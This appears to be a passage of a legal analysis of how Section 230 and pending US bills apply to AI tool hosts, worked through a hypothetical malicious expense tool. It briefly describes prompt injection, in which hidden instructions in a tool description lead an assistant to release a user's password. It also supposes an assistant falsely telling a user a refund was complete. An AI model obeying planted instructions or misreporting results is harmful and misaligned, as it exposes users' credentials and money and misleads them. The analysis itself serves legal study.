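Whether Section 230 covers conduct beyond listing depends on where the harm came from. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) and *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). In *Lemmon*, parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The court let the claim proceed because Snap could have designed a safer filter without monitoring anyone's messages. In *Grindr*, a dating app had matched a 15-year-old boy with men who assaulted him. He argued that the app was defectively designed, but the court held that Section 230 barred his claims because they would have required Grindr to monitor what its users communicated to one another.

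Other courts draw the boundary differently. In October 2025, a Delaware court ruled that Section 230 barred claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple however the plaintiff labeled them, including as design defect claims (Goldman, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*). In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court let the state's case against Meta over Instagram's design proceed. Goldman (2026) wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may have ended it there.

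**Running the code.** If the expense tool ran on the company's own servers, a claim that the company should have spotted the theft in the code would still be a failure-to-vet claim, and *Grindr* would probably defeat it. The user would have a stronger claim if the server's poor isolation let one tool read passwords meant for another, because the company could fix that without inspecting any tool, as Snap could have fixed its filter.

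**Choosing the tool.** A complaint that the assistant should have recognized a dishonest tool faces the same difficulty, because the assistant would have to evaluate what developers submit. *Suddeth* would also help the company if a court accepted that selecting a tool resembles promoting an advertisement. The complaint about the bank login is stronger. *Lemmon* supports it because making the assistant ask first is a design change, like making a filter safer.

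The company might respond that the developer had tricked its assistant. Henderson and colleagues describe a researcher's website that could make ChatGPT disclose earlier parts of a user's conversation, and a tool's description could contain similar hidden instructions. Those instructions would be information provided by the developer. But the user could still blame the assistant's design for allowing a stranger's text to make it release a password.

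The company also could not easily attribute the choice to the software if courts reason as the Ninth Circuit did in its hacking-law ruling. Techdirt wrote of that ruling that the hard part is working out which person acted. Here, it could be the user, who asked for help with expenses, or the company, which designed the assistant to choose tools by itself.

**Restating the result.** Whether Section 230 covers the refund message depends on what the tool returned. If the tool returned "refund complete" and the assistant quoted it, the false statement came from the developer, and *O'Kroley* points toward protection. If the tool returned "refund requested" and the assistant wrote that the money was back, the assistant made the message false by changing the meaning, which is a material contribution. The user's case is clearest if the tool returned nothing about a refund and the assistant made it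 up.

### The price of improving a model

Henderson and colleagues see a perverse incentive in these rules, because a company that copies a stranger's encouragement of suicide word for word may keep its protection, while one that trains its model to answer more carefully may lose it. Congress meant to remove this kind of penalty after Prodigy's case. Copyright law, which Section 230 does not affect, creates the opposite incentive, because a company's claim of fair use weakens as an answer relies more on a single source.

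For most assistants, the incentive is probably weaker than this suggests. Henderson and colleagues say an untuned model is unlikely to have protection, so a company loses little protection by tuning it. The pressure is on companies whose systems could quote text but paraphrase it instead. A tool host makes that choice whenever it decides whether to show a tool's reply unchanged or have the model reword it to sound friendlier.

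Vetting tools does not put a host's protection at comparable risk. Apple reviewed Toast Plus and kept its defense in *Diep*, because approving an app adds nothing to it. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California federal court held that a platform could use generative AI to moderate content without losing its protection. By extension, a host could have an AI system scan its directory. If the same system rewrote developers' descriptions to attract more users, the host would be closer to Meta's position in *Bouck*.

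To ease the problem, Henderson and colleagues turn to subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. They read "otherwise objectionable" to include false and defamatory statements, and note that the subsection applies no matter who created the material. They therefore argue that a company should not face greater liability because it tried in good faith to remove false speech. They concede that courts might not extend the subsection to a model that delivers messages the company crafted. The subsection would not protect the refund message, because the complaint there is about what the assistant asserted, not about anything the company removed.

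### Proving the claim without Section 230

Henderson and colleagues expect AI companies to avoid most liability for false statements even where Section 230 does not apply. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Software has no state of mind, and a company's general awareness that its model makes mistakes may not count as knowledge that a particular statement was false. A private person only has to prove negligence, but that can still be difficult.

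The activist Robby Starbuck is testing those rules in a suit against Google over false statements by its AI. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but Starbuck has not yet proved his case.

Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation and ask instead whether the company followed standard practices for reducing false output. Companies that did would have a safe harbor from liability. These practices might include correcting a persistent error after a complaint, restricting answers on sensitive topics, and not using a purely generative system for a product presented as search. An equivalent rule for agents might require an assistant to check the payment record before it reports a refund.

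The expense-tool user would not be suing for defamation, so the main obstacle would be showing that the refund message caused a loss. The $5,000 was already gone when the assistant wrote the message. To recover the money through this claim, the user would have to show that they believed the message, delayed calling the bank, and so lost a chance to reverse the transfer.

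## What Senator Hawley's bill and later proposals would change

As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed none of the bills that would change how Section 230 applies to AI. The most direct attempt, Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill, would probably have let the expense-tool user sue over the host's failure to vet the tool, a claim courts would likely bar today. The bill would have changed little for a bare registry, and it would have treated hosts that use AI to vet tools worse than hosts that don't vet them at all.

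### The wording

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) in June 2023. The Senate text, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, would add one exception and one definition to the statute. Under the exception, Section 230 would not limit a claim against a service provider if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service".

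The exception covers civil claims and criminal charges under federal or state law. Section 230 already allows federal prosecutions, so the new exposure would come from civil suits and state prosecutions. The bill does not create a new right to sue.

The bill keeps (c)(2)(A), which protects good-faith removal, but not (c)(2)(B), which protects giving others the means to block material. If a host's AI scanner wrongly flags an honest tool and the developer sues, a host that removed the tool could still plead good faith, but one that gave users the scanner so they could block tools themselves would lose the defense written for that situation.

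Hawley's bill defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it would cover a language model used only to label tools "safe" or "unsafe", but not a simple classifier that can only produce a score.

### Four hosts

An AI company with its own tool directory would lose the defense whenever its assistant picked the harmful tool. The result is less certain if a user browses the directory and installs the tool manually. The company could argue that it only approved a listing, which involved no AI. It could also argue that its directory and its assistant are separate services, since the bill refers to AI use "by the interactive computer service" and not by the company behind it. The bill does not specify what counts as a separate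 service.

A company that runs only a registry, with no AI model of its own, would keep its Section 230 defense. Agents may search the registry and run the tools they find, but those agents belong to other companies.

It is harder to tell whether the exception covers a registry that uses AI for search or descriptions. If the registry's AI rewrote a thief's description of a tool to attract more users, the exception would cover a claim over that description. If the AI only corrected the grammar and the tool later stole money, the better reading is that the registry keeps its defense, because the conduct underlying the claim is the failure to check the code. Still, "involves" does not require the AI to have caused the harm, and a plaintiff might need only a plausible allegation to avoid early dismissal.

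That reading would not help a registry that vets tools with a language model, because the vetting is the conduct underlying a failure-to-vet claim. The registry would lose its Section 230 defense, while a registry that checked nothing would keep it. Prodigy was in a similar position in 1995. The bill would also undercut *Ryan v. X Corp.*, which let a platform moderate with generative AI and stay protected.

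If a marketplace's outside developers put generative AI in their tools, the bill's effect on the marketplace depends on what "provision" means. In ordinary speech, a store provides the apps it distributes, and a marketplace that runs a tool on its own servers provides it in a stronger sense. The marketplace would argue that it provides a listing, while the developer provides the AI. If that argument failed, the bill would remove the protection that Henderson and colleagues conclude companies probably have when they host other people's models. Carson concedes that platforms may stay protected for hosting users' AI-made content, but this does not settle the question, because hosting a finished report is different from hosting the tool that wrote it.

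### The expense-tool case under the bill

The bill would help the user most with the claim that the company failed to vet the tool. The company's assistant selected and ran the tool, so the user could argue that the conduct involved the company's AI. The company would reply that its staff approved the tool months earlier without using any AI. The user has the better argument if the complaint treats the approval and the selection as one course of conduct, and a very strong one if a language model reviewed the tool.

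The complaint about the bank login probably falls outside Section 230 already, so the bill would mainly remove doubt. The same is true of the refund message if the assistant made it up. If the assistant accurately quoted a false message from the tool, the bill would take away a defense the company probably has now. The claim that the company misdescribed its reviews would hardly change, because Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements.

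### Reasons and objections

Senator Hawley's office (2023) gave deepfakes as its main example in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. Hawley said Congress had made mistakes with "Big Tech" on Section 230 and should not repeat them with generative AI. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to be held responsible for business decisions they make while developing products. Those reasons apply much better to a company that built an assistant than to a marketplace that listed someone else's software.

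The policy group TechFreedom organized the main opposition. Fourteen organizations, including the ACLU and Americans for Prosperity, signed the *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (CCIA, 2023). They objected that the bill's definition covers autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers, and that the exception applies even when the AI added nothing unlawful. They gave the example of a musician who writes libelous lyrics and has a platform's AI sing them. The platform would lose its Section 230 defense even though the musician wrote the libel.

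They also pointed out that a platform cannot reliably tell whether its own AI produced something a user posts. Tool hosts could face the same problem. If an AI company sells a coding assistant and also runs a tool directory, a thief might use the assistant to write a malicious tool and then list it in the directory. The company might not know that its AI was involved until somebody sued.

The signatories overstated the bill's effect when they said it would make almost any website liable for virtually everything posted to it. A company without Section 230 immunity can still win its case, and the bill removes immunity only if the AI has some connection to the conduct at issue. Their point about cost is stronger. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, argued that Google would probably still win a suit over an automatically generated search summary, but only after litigation that a start-up could not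 afford.

The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* predicted that AI companies "could not operate at all", because users would always find ways to extract harmful text. That prediction has not held up, since AI companies have kept operating even though no appeals court appears to have given them Section 230 protection since then.

### Does the bill imply that AI is protected now?

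Masnick asked why Hawley and Blumenthal would need the bill if Section 230 didn't already cover AI companies. Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023) inferred the opposite, that the bill strengthened the case against protection. Carson later gave the best answer to Masnick. He thinks the statute's text plainly excludes a model's output, but wants Congress to say so before lower courts follow *Zeran* and extend the protection too far.

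Carson's answer is sound for generated output. A legislature can clarify a rule that it believes already exists, and a bill that never passed is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1996. But the sponsors' word "clarify" describes only part of the bill. The bill would probably confirm existing law by removing the defense for a refund message that the assistant invented, but it would change the law by removing the defense for a stranger's malicious tool because a language model scanned the code.

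### How the bill failed

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Senator Hawley's office (2023), in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and it appears not to have been reintroduced by early December 2026. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, a selective survey, does not mention a reintroduction.

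This makes Carson's March 2026 testimony confusing. He urged senators to enact a bill by "Senators Hawley and Durbin" that would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. A footnote in *Learning From Section 230*, a republished version of the testimony, cites S. 1993. Hawley had introduced that bill with Blumenthal, and it was no longer pending. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, did have an AI liability bill pending, but it works differently.

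### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It defines an AI system broadly enough to cover most agent tools. It also counts financial injury as harm, so the victim could recover the stolen $5,000, which ordinary product liability law often does not allow.

The bill separates developers, who design or own a system, from deployers, who use or operate one. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. But if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, a court may hold the deployer liable in the developer's place.

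That rule could matter more to tool hosts than anything in S. 1993, because the developer of a malicious tool has often disappeared. A registry that only lists tools should not be liable under it, because the registry neither uses nor operates them. The company in the expense-tool case is more likely to be liable, because its assistant called the tool. It might argue that the user was using the tool, but that argument is weak when the user never chose the tool. As the assistant's developer, the company would also be liable if the user proved that it had carelessly designed how the assistant handles passwords and that this caused the loss.

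The bill does not mention Section 230. Calling AI a product probably does not rule out the defense by itself, although an article in the National Law Review argues that it does. Section 230 applies to federal claims too, and courts ask where the duty comes from. A host sued in place of a missing developer would argue that the claim punishes it for publishing someone else's tool. The user would reply that the duty comes from operating the tool, and that reply should usually succeed.

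The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *AI LEAD Act*. If it passed, it would apply to any suit filed afterwards, even if the harm happened before it passed.

### A narrower amendment, and repeal

The *Deepfake Liability Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would add "the use of a generative model" to the ways a company can create or develop content. The company would then count as having created or developed the refund message, but not the developer's tool, so the bill avoids the main fault in S. 1993.

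Two other provisions could still hurt hosts. The same amendment adds "solicitation" and "encouragement", which might apply to a host that pays developers to build particular tools. The bill also makes (c)(1) available only to services with a reasonable process for handling cyberstalking and intimate-image abuse. Read literally, this condition means a volunteer tool registry without such a process would lose (c)(1) for every claim, including claims about stolen money.

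Other bills would repeal Section 230 altogether. Durbin and Lindsey Graham's Sunset Section 230 Act would do so two years after enactment, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal are both sponsors. The Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) describes a House bill that sets the repeal date at December 31, 2026. The *PROTECT Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would simply repeal the section. None of these bills appears to have become law.

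Repeal would expose even a registry that only lists tools to claims that it failed to vet them, though users would still have to show that the registry owed them a duty to check. Repeal would also remove Section 230(c)(2)(A), so a host that took down a suspicious tool would lose its good-faith defense if the developer sued. According to Public Knowledge, Representative Harriet Hageman's proposal would narrow that defense by replacing "otherwise objectionable" with "unlawful". A host could still use the defense after removing a tool that steals, but perhaps not after removing one that handles passwords carelessly.

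### Overriding state law

Most of the expense-tool user's claims arise under state law, so a federal override could protect the company even where Section 230 does not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. An override limited to statutes written for AI would not block an ordinary negligence claim. If the override covered general liability law, hosts would have a broader defense than Section 230 gives them, because they would not have to show that they were publishing anything.

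Senate negotiators were working on another override in September, but no text was public at that point. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. That duty would not help someone who had lost $5,000.

Carson says that overriding state law without federal rules to replace it would create a new immunity. One of the replacements he suggests is compulsory liability insurance, with premiums based on a system's risk. If the insurance covered tool developers, it could pay people harmed by tools whose developers had disappeared.

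Two proposals from the autumn would expand liability instead. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said that the bill would hold companies responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). The bill as introduced sets different standards for developers and operators, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking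 in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A host that only listed a malicious tool would be neither developer nor operator of the agent that ran it. The company in the expense-tool case could be both, but the user would still have to show that the theft counted as hacking and that the company met the conditions for either developer or operator liability.
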